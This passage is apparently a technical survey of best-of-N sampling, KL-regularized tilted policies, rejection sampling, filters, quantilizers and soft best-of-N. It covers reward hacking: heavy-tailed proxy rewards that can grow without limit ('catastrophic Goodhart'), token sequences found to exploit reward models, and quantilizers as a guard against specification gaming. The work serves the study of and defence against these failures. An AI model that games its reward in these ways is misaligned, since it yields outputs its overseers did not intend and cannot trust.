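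Beirami and colleagues prove that with ties or repeated responses the formula is only an upper bound on the win rate. When different responses always have different scores, the formula overstates the win rate by at most $(N-1)/2$ times the probability that two independent draws are identical. As N grows, the overstatement approaches half the probability of the top-scoring response. In the earlier model with two equally likely responses, best-of-N's win rate therefore levels off at 0.75. No policy could do better in that model, because half of all opponents are the top response itself.

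Since win rate is the average of $u$, finding the policy with the highest win rate is the problem we have just solved, with $u$ in place of the reward. The answer is a tilted policy whose density on the quantile line is

$$g_c(u) = \frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1}.$$

The constant $c$ plays the role of $1/\beta$, and a larger $c$ means a larger divergence. Gui and colleagues derive this policy and its win rate and divergence:

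$$W(c) = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c(e^c-1)}, \qquad D(c) = c\,W(c) - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

At N = 4, best-of-N has a divergence of 0.636 nats and a win rate of 0.800. The optimal policy with the same divergence, $D(c) = 0.636$, has $c \approx 4.92$ and a win rate of about 0.804. Gui and colleagues find that the gap in win rate is largest at N = 2, where it is under one percentage point. The table below compares best-of-N with the optimum for win rate and for a normally distributed raw score with standard deviation 1.

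| N | Divergence, in nats | Win rate, best-of-N | Highest possible win rate | Gain in a normal score, best-of-N | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.6667 | 0.6759 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.8000 | 0.8040 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

At N = 4, the optimal policy in the win-rate comparison makes the very best responses 4.95 times as likely as the reference policy does, while best-of-4 makes them at most 4 times as likely. The optimal policy also occasionally returns the very worst responses, which best-of-4 almost never does. These differences have little effect on the average quantile.

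Randomizing the number of draws removes most of the remaining gap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution, and finds numerically that it is almost optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed, as quantiles are. For instance, if the number of draws is one plus a Poisson variable with mean 3, the win rate is 0.7722 at a KL divergence of 0.495 nats, where the optimum is 0.7724.

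All these curves assume continuous scores. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that repeated responses can only make best-of-N's trade-off worse than the continuous curve, so that a win rate of $\tau$ always requires a KL divergence of at least $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} + \frac{1}{\tau} - 2$ nats. In their example with three responses of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, best-of-N and the win-rate optimum return the responses with visibly different frequencies, but the two curves of win rate against divergence nearly coincide.

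### When best-of-N is exactly optimal

Best-of-N is a tilted policy with $\log u$ as its reward, as *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also notes. The optimality proof therefore applies to it, so no policy at the same divergence has a higher average $\log u$. Best-of-N is exactly optimal for raw reward if that reward equals $\log u$ up to a shift and a change of scale.

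Suppose that $r = \log u$, so the highest possible score is 0. The average score is $-1$ under the reference policy and $-1/N$ under best-of-N. Best-of-4 therefore raises the average by 0.75 at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, and no policy can raise it more at that divergence.

The converse result of Balasundaram and Rameshwar, mentioned earlier, is for outputs of length one, where a single symbol is the whole output. It also determines how the scores must be distributed. Let $F(\ell)$ be the probability that a reference response scores at most $\ell$. For the two policies to coincide, their density ratios must agree at every score:

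$$N F(\ell)^{N-1} = \frac{e^{\ell/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that $\log F(\ell)$ must be a straight line in $\ell$. Since $F$ reaches 1 at the highest possible score, $b$, the only solution is a shifted exponential:

$$F(\ell) = e^{(\ell-b)/s} \quad \text{for } \ell \le b, \qquad s = \beta(N-1).$$

The argument uses only the distribution of scores, so it also covers long responses if we treat each one as a single unit. But the distribution is unusual, with scores most common just below a hard ceiling and thinning out into a long tail of failures. A quarter of responses are within $0.29s$ of the ceiling. This might describe a model that nearly always does a task almost perfectly but occasionally fails badly. It doesn't describe a bell-shaped score, for which best-of-N gains 91% to 94% of the possible amount in the table above. The three-response example is worse still because its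 scores have the opposite shape, with most responses near the bottom and a rare one far above them.

Best-of-N also can't adjust when scores vary more on some prompts than on others. Suppose the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the KL divergence may average at most one nat. A policy with a KL divergence of one nat on every prompt gains at most 2.83 on average. A tilted policy with the same $\beta$ everywhere has a KL divergence of 0.2 nats on the first group and 1.8 on the second, and gains 3.16. Best-of-N with a fixed N has about the same KL divergence on both groups. This is no disadvantage for win rate, because the best achievable curve of win rate against KL divergence is the same for every prompt and has diminishing returns, so an equal split is best.

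### Long responses

Yang and colleagues study an idealized model that draws each of $m$ tokens independently from the same distribution, with a reward that is the sum of token scores. They let the number of sampled responses grow exponentially with length, $N = e^{m\delta}$, and compare best-of-N with the tilted policy whose KL divergence from the original model is $m\delta$ nats. As $m$ grows, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

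The proof uses the probability that a long response reaches an average token score of $s$ or more. For any $s$ above the usual average, this probability shrinks roughly as $e^{-mJ(s)}$, where $J(s)$ grows with $s$. With $e^{m\delta}$ draws, we should expect at least one such response if $J(s)$ is below $\delta$, and none if it is above. The best draw's average therefore converges to the score where $J(s) = \delta$, and the tilted policy has the same average score in the limit. Best-of-N's divergence never exceeds $\log N = m\delta$, so the earlier bound of $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats applies. Since the reward shortfall per token vanishes, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted policy vanishes too.

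The policies still differ under these assumptions, because the tilted policy draws its tokens independently and best-of-N makes them depend on one another. In a two-token example from Yang and colleagues, best-of-N with N = 2 puts the highest-scoring token in each position about 33% of the time. It puts that token in both positions 8% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if the positions were independent.

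Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extend the limit theorem to outputs with memory. In their model, each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, and the reward is a sum of local contributions, such as penalties for repetition. This form of dependence describes language models much better than independence does, since a model with a limited context window also conditions only on a bounded stretch of text. The additive reward is harder to accept, because some rewards aren't sums of local scores. For example, one wrong step can invalidate a proof even if every other step is correct.

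The number of draws is an even bigger obstacle. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 150 draws, but a 1,000-token response needs about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In practice N stays fixed as responses get longer, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the simplest version of the model, with independent tokens and additive scores, a long response's total score is approximately normal. The table's last two columns then apply, and best-of-16 gains about 92% of what the tilted policy would, however long the response is.

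Yang and colleagues also report that best-of-N and the tilted policy are close even without taking a limit. With randomly generated models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01 figure may partly reflect the usual way of generating random rewards. Their reward is the logarithm of a probability, and a common way to make random probabilities is to draw uniform numbers and rescale them to sum to one. If they did this, the reward is the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant, which is exactly the case where the two policies coincide.

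### Reward grows at most with the square root of the divergence

How much can any policy gain, even the best one? The first equation in the optimality proof gives a limit. Its left side can't be negative, so for every positive $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z.$$

The constant $Z$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so it depends heavily on how common very high scores are. A score is sub-Gaussian if its extreme values are no more common than those of some normal distribution. More exactly, if $\mu$ is the reference policy's average score, there must be a number $\sigma$ such that $\log Z \le \mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ for every $\beta$. Writing $D$ for the divergence, we get

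$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \;\le\; \beta D + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2D}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

Mroueh proves a bound of this form for sub-Gaussian rewards, motivated by earlier experiments in which reward gains grew roughly as the square root of the divergence. For a normal score, the tilted policy reaches the bound exactly, which gives the $\sqrt{2D}$ in the table's last column. Every score with a fixed range is sub-Gaussian, with $\sigma$ at most half the width of the range. A pass-or-fail score of 0 or 1 can therefore rise by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.

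The limit on the reward gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the limit takes four times the divergence. For best-of-N, quadrupling the divergence from 1.84 nats means increasing the number of draws from 16 to about 4,200.

### Heavy-tailed scores

The bound fails if very high scores are too common. Suppose the probability that a reference response scores above $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. The average score is then 2, but the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so $Z$ is infinite and the tilted policy doesn't exist. Policies can then have arbitrarily high expected scores within any KL divergence limit above zero.

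A policy can exploit this by drawing from the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise returning a response that scores above 10,000. Such responses have a reference probability of $e^{-100}$. The policy's divergence is only about 0.09 nats, and its expected score rises by about 10. If it instead departs from the reference policy one time in ten thousand, to return a response that scores above 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.10 nats and the expected score rises by about 100. The divergence added by returning a rare response at a given frequency grows with the logarithm of its rarity, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the score grows faster than that.

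Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cite a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that covers heavy-tailed distributions in general. Kwa and colleagues call the danger "catastrophic Goodhart", because the proxy reward can grow without limit while the policy seems to stay close to the base model. Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence of an order $\alpha$ greater than 1:

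$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Raising the density ratio to a power penalizes rare responses much more heavily. The first policy above has a KL divergence of 0.09 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 86 nats.

Their bound covers scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, for some scale $K$. A normal distribution has $\theta = 2$, an exponential one has $\theta = 1$, and smaller values mean heavy tails. The gain in expected reward is then at most of order

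$$\big(D_\alpha + C_{\alpha,\theta}\big)^{1/\theta},$$

where $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. With $\theta = 2$ this is a square root again, and with $\theta = 1/2$, as in the example, it is a square. The bound is useful for its rate of growth more than for its value. Even at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero, it allows a positive gain.

The gain from best-of-N is finite for any given N because no response becomes more than N times as likely. Its Rényi divergence of any order is at most $\log N$, so Zhang and colleagues can bound its gain by a multiple of $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$ for large N. In the example with $\theta = 1/2$, best-of-16 has an expected score of about 13, a gain of 11, and best-of-1,000 has an expected score of about 58. A policy constrained only by a KL limit could exceed these gains with a divergence of a tenth of a nat.

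Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for, so in one set of experiments they made the scores heavy-tailed artificially. In another, they searched for token sequences that exploit weaknesses in a reward model, and these sequences produced extreme scores. A real model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its expected score can't be infinite, but a few extremely high scores can still cause the same problem if an optimizer finds them.

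For continuous scores, no policy with the same Rényi divergence of order $N/(N-1)$ has a higher win rate than best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy with the highest expected reward under a Rényi limit usually has a density ratio proportional to $(r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ above some threshold $t$, and zero below it. If the reward is the quantile $u$, the threshold is zero and $\alpha = N/(N-1)$, this ratio is proportional to $u^{N-1}$, which is best-of-N. The order $N/(N-1)$ approaches 1 as N grows, and at 1 Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, which fits with how quickly the win-rate gap in the table disappears.

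## What do rejection sampling and filtering sample from?

With best-of-N, one chooses the number of draws, and the implied policy follows from it. Rejection sampling instead starts with a target policy, and the number of draws depends on how large the target's density ratio gets. The method, which John von Neumann described in 1951, samples from the target exactly if the density ratio has a known upper bound.

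### Exact draws at a cost of M per response

Let $\pi$ be the target policy, and suppose that no response is more than $M$ times as likely under $\pi$ as under the reference policy. Rejection sampling then accepts a candidate $y$ with probability

$$a(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A single draw produces $y$ and is accepted with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,a(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/M$. Because $M$ is the same for every response, an accepted response is an exact draw from $\pi$. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance probability of $1/M$ per draw, so the procedure takes $M$ draws on average, though for large $M$ about one run in twenty takes more than $3M$.

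Suppose we accept each response with a probability equal to its quantile $u$. This takes two draws on average and gives the density $2u$ on the quantile line, which is best-of-2. Accepting with probability $u^{N-1}$ takes N draws on average and reproduces best-of-N. But this rejection sampling requires the quantile of every response, whereas best-of-N only has to rank the responses it has drawn.

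Multiplying all the acceptance probabilities by a constant changes the average number of draws but not the implied policy. In the three-response example, accepting each response with probability equal to its score takes 11.7 draws on average. Dividing these probabilities by the top score, 0.820, so that C is always accepted, gives the same policy in 9.6 draws.

### The cost of sampling from the tilted policy

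The tilted policy has density ratio $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which is largest at the highest possible score, $r_{\max}$. If $M$ is the ratio at that score, the acceptance probability is $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$. The constant $Z$ has cancelled, so rejection sampling can draw from the tilted policy without the sum over every possible response. The average cost is

$$M = \frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z} \le e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta},$$

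where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest score. The cost comes close to this limit when nearly all responses score near the bottom and high scores are extremely rare. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 draws. If the scores are spread evenly over the same range, the average is only about 10.

Rejection sampling also needs many candidates when scores are bell-shaped. Suppose scores have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a ceiling of 5, which the reference policy almost never reaches. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy is only 0.5 nats from the reference policy, but each exact draw takes about 90 candidates. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is 2 nats away and each draw takes about 3,000. Best-of-16 is 1.84 nats away and takes 16 candidates. For a normal score, it gains 92% as much as a tilted policy at the same distance. Rejection sampling needs nearly all of its extra candidates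 because it scales its acceptance probabilities to allow for the rare response at the ceiling.

The ceiling on the density ratio may also be unknown or may not exist. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) give the example of two Poisson distributions with means 10 and 11. The density ratio of the second to the first is $e^{-1}\,1.1^x$, which grows without limit even though the two distributions look similar.

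### Truncated rejection sampling

The natural remedy is to choose a smaller $M$ anyway and accept every response whose ratio exceeds it. The acceptance probability becomes the smaller of 1 and $\pi(y \mid x)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. This caps each response's probability at $M$ times its reference probability, and the amount of target probability lost above the cap is the $\mathcal{E}_M$ divergence:

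$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \max\{\pi(y \mid x) - M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),\, 0\}.$$

At $M = 1$ this is the total variation distance. It shrinks as $M$ grows, and it reaches zero when $M$ equals the largest density ratio. The accepted response follows the capped distribution, rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi_M(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{\pi(y \mid x),\, M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\}}{1-\mathcal{E}_M(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

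In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted policy returns C 19.7% of the time, and exact sampling takes 3.9 draws on average. A cap of $M = 2$ limits C's probability to 0.10 before rescaling, so $\mathcal{E}_2 \approx 0.097$. The sampler then returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.655, 0.235 and 0.111, and takes 2.2 draws on average. The cap truncates only C, the highest-scoring response, because the tilted policy differs most from the reference policy there.

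Eikema and colleagues call this method quasi-rejection sampling. They prove that the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target is at most the probability, under the target, that a response's ratio exceeds the cap. In the Poisson example, an acceptance rate of one in four is enough to bring the distance below 0.0001. The candidates needn't come from the model that defines the target. In one experiment, the target was the small GPT-2 model restricted to texts that contain the word "Wikileaks", which only about one GPT-2 text in 10,000 does. Drawing candidates from a suitably prompted GPT-2 or a model fine-tuned for the task, then correcting with the density ratio, gave a good approximation with far fewer draws.

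A harder test used a GPT-2 model that writes biographies, 1.8% of them about scientists and 7.5% about women. The target policy writes only about scientists, half of them women, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. Eikema and colleagues drew candidates from a model trained to approximate this target, and 69.0% of the candidates were about scientists and 27.3% about women. Accepting one candidate in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%, and accepting one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. At one in ten, the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27, so a sampler can nearly meet the stated requirements while its distribution still differs substantially from the target.

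They estimate these distances from a million candidates, an advantage over many approximate samplers, whose error is hard to measure. But the estimate can't account for a response with a very large density ratio that never appears among the candidates.

In *Energy-Inspired Models*, Lawson, Tucker and colleagues (2019) train the implied policy itself. They treat the truncated sampler's output distribution as the model, rather than as a flawed approximation to some other model.

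### How many draws does a target require?

A cap on the ratio still leaves the number of draws open-ended. If the budget is N draws and none passes, the procedure has to return something else. The total variation distance between its output and the target is then at most

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \exp\left(-\frac{N\,(1-\mathcal{E}_M(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}))}{M}\right).$$

The second term bounds the chance that all N draws fail. Raising $M$ reduces the loss from truncation but makes this failure more likely. For a fixed $M$, the first term remains no matter how many draws are made.

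No other rule for choosing among $N$ draws can do much better than rejection sampling, as *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows. Any such rule has a density ratio of at most $N$, just as best-of-N does, so its output is at least $\mathcal{E}_N$ away from the target. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $M$ be the smallest cap for which $\mathcal{E}_M \le \varepsilon$. No rule can get within $\varepsilon$ of the target with fewer than $M$ draws, while truncated rejection sampling gets within roughly $2\varepsilon$ with about $M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws.

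KL divergence is a poor guide to the number of draws needed. Block and Polyanskiy show that if all we know is that the target is $D$ nats away, this number can grow exponentially in $D/\varepsilon$. The earlier policy that raised a harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred had a divergence of only 0.08 nats, but any selection rule needs at least 5,000 draws to match it within 0.005, because the rule has to produce the harmful response at least half as often as the target does. If we instead have a limit on the mean squared density ratio, the number of draws grows only as $1/\varepsilon$.

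A better-known result on the number of draws concerns importance sampling, which estimates an average under the target by weighting draws from the reference policy by their density ratios. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about $e^D$ draws are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the density ratio is usually close to its average, $D$. The harmful-response example doesn't meet this condition, because the log ratio is about $-0.01$ for 99% of the target's responses and about 9.2 for the rest.

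The condition is more plausible for long outputs, where the log ratio is a sum of many small contributions. Suppose an output consists of 100 independent yes-or-no choices. The reference policy makes each one correctly half the time, and the target does so three quarters of the time. The divergence is 13.1 nats, so $e^D$ is about 480,000. Exact rejection sampling needs about $4 \times 10^{17}$ draws, because an output with all 100 choices correct is $1.5^{100}$ times as likely under the target. A calculation based on the variance of the estimate gives about five billion, but Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that such calculations often give far more draws than good accuracy requires. The figure of 480,000 is only a rough guide, because the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.8 nats, a factor of more than 100 in either direction. For the related problem of estimating the probability of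 a rare event, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) replaces the separate upper and lower bounds with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

### A filter conditions on passing

Filtering is the case in which rejection sampling is simplest. If a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses pass, the filter's implied policy is the reference policy conditioned on a pass:

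$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p} \quad \text{if } y \text{ passes, and 0 otherwise.}$$

Every response that passes has density ratio $1/p$. The KL divergence is therefore exactly $\log(1/p)$, and getting one passing response takes $1/p$ draws on average. Unlike the best-of-N formulas, these aren't affected by ties or repeated responses.

Any policy that returns only passing responses has a divergence from the reference policy equal to $\log(1/p)$ plus its divergence from the filtered policy, where $p$ is the reference policy's pass rate. The filtered policy is therefore the closest policy to the reference that always passes. In the Wikileaks experiment, filtering GPT-2's output sampled exactly from this policy, though it needed about 10,000 draws per text.

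When the score is only pass or fail, best-of-N is a filter limited to N samples, which is why its divergence levelled off at $\log(1/p)$ in the earlier programming example.

### A filter and best-of-N at the same win rate

A filter can also use a graded score and keep only the top share $q$ of responses. The quantile of a returned response is then uniform between $1-q$ and 1, so the win rate against the reference policy is $1-q/2$. To match best-of-N's win rate of $N/(N+1)$, the filter must keep the top $2/(N+1)$ of responses, which is 40% for $N = 4$.

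| N | Win rate of both | Share the filter keeps | Divergence, best-of-N | Divergence, filter | Largest density ratio, best-of-N | Largest density ratio, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.405 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 40.0% | 0.636 | 0.916 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 11.8% | 1.835 | 2.140 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.1% | 3.174 | 3.481 | 64 | 32.5 |

The filter always has a larger KL divergence than best-of-N, and the difference approaches $1-\log 2 \approx 0.31$ nats as N grows. A filter with a cutoff at the 60th percentile, for example, multiplies the probabilities of responses at the 61st and 99th percentiles by the same factor, but never returns one at the 59th. Best-of-N has a smaller KL divergence because it changes the probabilities gradually across percentiles.

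The order reverses if we compare the largest density ratios. Suppose no response may become more than $M$ times as likely. The best policy under this limit is the filter. It makes responses $M$ times as likely, starting with the best, until the top $1/M$ of responses have all the probability. With $M = 4$, the filter's win rate is 0.875, compared with 0.8 for best-of-4.

Keeping only the top quarter gets this higher win rate with the same average of four draws. The filter can stop as soon as a response passes, but about 6% of the time it needs more than ten draws. It also needs a separate cutoff score for each prompt, because a single fixed threshold might pass half the answers to an easy question and almost none to a hard one.

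One can avoid setting a threshold by drawing a batch of $N$ responses and choosing at random from its top fraction. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes this as a safeguard against imperfect scores. The win rate, as measured by the score, is at most $1/N$ below that of the exact filter. For instance, choosing at random from the best 8 of 20 draws gives a win rate of 0.786 instead of 0.8. But this uses 20 draws, while a filter with a known threshold would need 2.5 on average.

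### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the top-share filter as a design for AI agents and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that takes a base distribution over actions, such as one reflecting what a person would probably do, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top few percent. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked action may find a strategy that the utility function rates highly only because the function leaves something out. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose such a strategy if it is rare in the base distribution.

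Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be a cost that the score ignores. Since a $q$-quantilizer makes no response more than $1/q$ times as likely,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

If the reference policy's responses do one dollar of hidden damage on average, responses picked from the top 10% do at most ten dollars on average. By the same argument, best-of-N multiplies the average damage by at most N. A filter with a win rate of 0.8 therefore multiplies it by at most 2.5, while best-of-4, which has the same win rate, has a bound of 4, even though best-of-4 is closer to the reference policy in KL divergence.

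The bound holds for every cost function, including one designed to do the most damage. Suppose the reference policy's average hidden cost is $k$, and the proxy reward is the quantile itself. The guaranteed total is then $1-q/2-k/q$, which is largest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$. With $k = 0.02$, keeping the top 20% is best and guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.48 for the unfiltered reference policy. If $k$ is 0.5 or more, not filtering is best. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong forum post, points out more generally that filtering helps only if fairly common actions score well above average.

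The assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial is essential. Suppose 1% of responses have a hidden value of $+100$, another 1% have a hidden value of $-100$, and the rest have none, so the average is zero. A filter that keeps the top half by score might remove all the beneficial responses and keep all the harmful ones, which would lower the average to $-2$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only the unfiltered base distribution has any guarantee.

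Carey also tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a pinball game, with human play as the base distribution. In all three, they achieved higher true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy reward. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players in only one control task, with $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two environments. The guarantee applied only in the pinball game, so it doesn't explain the improvement over imitation in the control task.

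Repeated filtering weakens the guarantee. If an agent picks from the top half at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Checks that make mistakes

A filter guarantees that a response passes the check, which is not the same as being good. Let $b$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that are bad, $f$ the probability that a bad response passes, and $t$ the probability that a good one does. By Bayes' rule, the bad share among the responses that pass is

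$$\frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)t}.$$

Suppose 70% of a model's programs are wrong, and a test suite passes 5% of wrong programs and 95% of correct ones. Then 32% of all programs pass, and 10.9% of those are wrong. This share doesn't depend on the number of draws, since sampling stops at the first pass. Filtering makes wrong programs much rarer overall, but it makes each wrong program that can pass the tests about three times as likely.

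The same tests do far worse on a harder problem. If 99% of the model's programs are wrong, 5.9% of its programs pass, and 84% of those are wrong. The filter then needs 17 draws on average, instead of 3, to find a program that passes. A second test suite with the same error rates would cut the wrong share on the easier problem from 10.9% to 0.6%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first suite's. If both suites miss the same bugs, the second removes few of the remaining wrong programs.

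### When nothing passes

With a budget of 16 draws, the chance that no program passes is 0.2% on the easier problem and 38% on the harder one, so what the system returns in that case matters mostly on hard prompts. On the harder problem, if it returns one of the failed programs, about 90% of its answers are wrong. If it returns nothing, it answers 62% of the time, and 84% of those answers are wrong.

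If truncated rejection sampling accepts none of its N responses and returns the first one, that response comes from the reference policy conditioned on rejection. Huang and colleagues analyze this version and describe the fallback as sampling from the base model. However, with a strict filter, the returned response is certain to be one that the filter was meant to exclude, while a fresh draw would still pass with probability $p$.

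In their experiments with a related sampler, they returned the highest-scoring candidate instead. They report a small dip in accuracy at some settings and attribute it to this fallback, which is used more often when the budget is small. They still consider it reasonable, because best-of-N should perform well when N is small.

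## What changes when the choice is random but weighted by score?

Soft best-of-N always returns one of its N draws, so a run can't end with nothing accepted. It picks the draw at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, and its two settings are N and the temperature $\lambda$. Claudio Mayrink Verdun and colleagues gave the method its name in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*.

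### The implied policy

A response $y$ can turn up in any of the N positions, and the chance of picking it depends on the other N − 1 draws. Averaging over those draws gives the density ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_{N,\lambda}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{r(x,Y_i)/\lambda}}\right].$$

The formula gives the two limits described earlier: the reference policy when $\lambda$ is very large and best-of-N when $\lambda$ approaches zero. Soft best-of-N converges to the tilted policy when $\lambda$ stays fixed and N grows, because the sum divided by N approaches $Z$, the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\lambda}$. The ratio then approaches $e^{r/\lambda}/Z$, which gives the tilted policy with $\beta = \lambda$.

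Statisticians have used the same rule since the 1980s under the name sampling-importance-resampling. To sample approximately from a target distribution, they draw N candidates from another distribution, weight each by the ratio of its target density to its density under the distribution it was drawn from, and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. If the target is the tilted policy, the weights are $e^{r/\lambda}/Z$, and $Z$ cancels when they are normalized. *Uniform Race* (2026), on approximate rejection sampling, cites soft best-of-N alongside the original resampling papers.

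An iterated version keeps the chosen response, draws N − 1 new ones and chooses again among all N. This step does not change the tilted policy, so repeating it removes the error from a small N. Each step may pick the old response again, but *Iterated sampling importance resampling with adaptive number of proposals* (2025) proves that this becomes less likely as N grows.

Soft best-of-N can also be run as ordinary best-of-N with noisy scores. Give each candidate a random alarm clock that rings at rate $e^{r/\lambda}$. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is exactly the soft selection probability. Minus the logarithm of a clock's ringing time is $r/\lambda$ plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, so the first clock to ring belongs to the candidate with the largest value of

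$$\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\lambda} + G_i.$$

The noise has a standard deviation of about $1.28\lambda$ in units of the score, so two candidates whose scores differ by much less than this are nearly equally likely to be chosen.

### How quickly does it approach the tilted policy?

In the three-response example with $\lambda = 0.5$, A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and weights 1.03, 1.39 and 5.16. For N = 2, the draws are two Cs with probability 0.0025, one C and one A with probability 0.075, and one C and one B with probability 0.02. Soft selection picks C over A 83% of the time and over B 79% of the time, so soft best-of-2 returns C with probability 0.081. The other rows below come from the same calculation with more draws.

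| N | A | B | C | KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-N | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.216 | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.626 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.0062 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.595 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.00007 | 0.0046 |
| Tilted policy | 0.591 | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0 | 0 |

The upper bound is the main theorem of Verdun and colleagues. Let $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}/Z$ be the tilted policy's density ratio, and let $S$ be the reference policy's average of $w^2$. The average of a reciprocal is never below the reciprocal of the average, so the formula for the implied policy gives

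$$\pi_{N,\lambda}(y \mid x) \ge \pi_\lambda(y \mid x)\,\frac{N}{N-1+w(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging under the tilted policy then gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{N,\lambda}) \le \log\left(1+\frac{S-1}{N}\right),$$

which falls as $1/N$. In the example, $S$ is 1.47.

They also state a converse, that the total variation distance between the two policies is at least a positive constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$. This would mean that the divergence can't fall faster than $1/N$. But the converse contradicts the inequality used to prove the theorem. If no response is more than $M$ times as likely under the tilted policy as under the reference policy, that inequality limits the total variation distance to $(M-1)/(N+M-1)$, which for large $N$ is smaller than any positive constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$.

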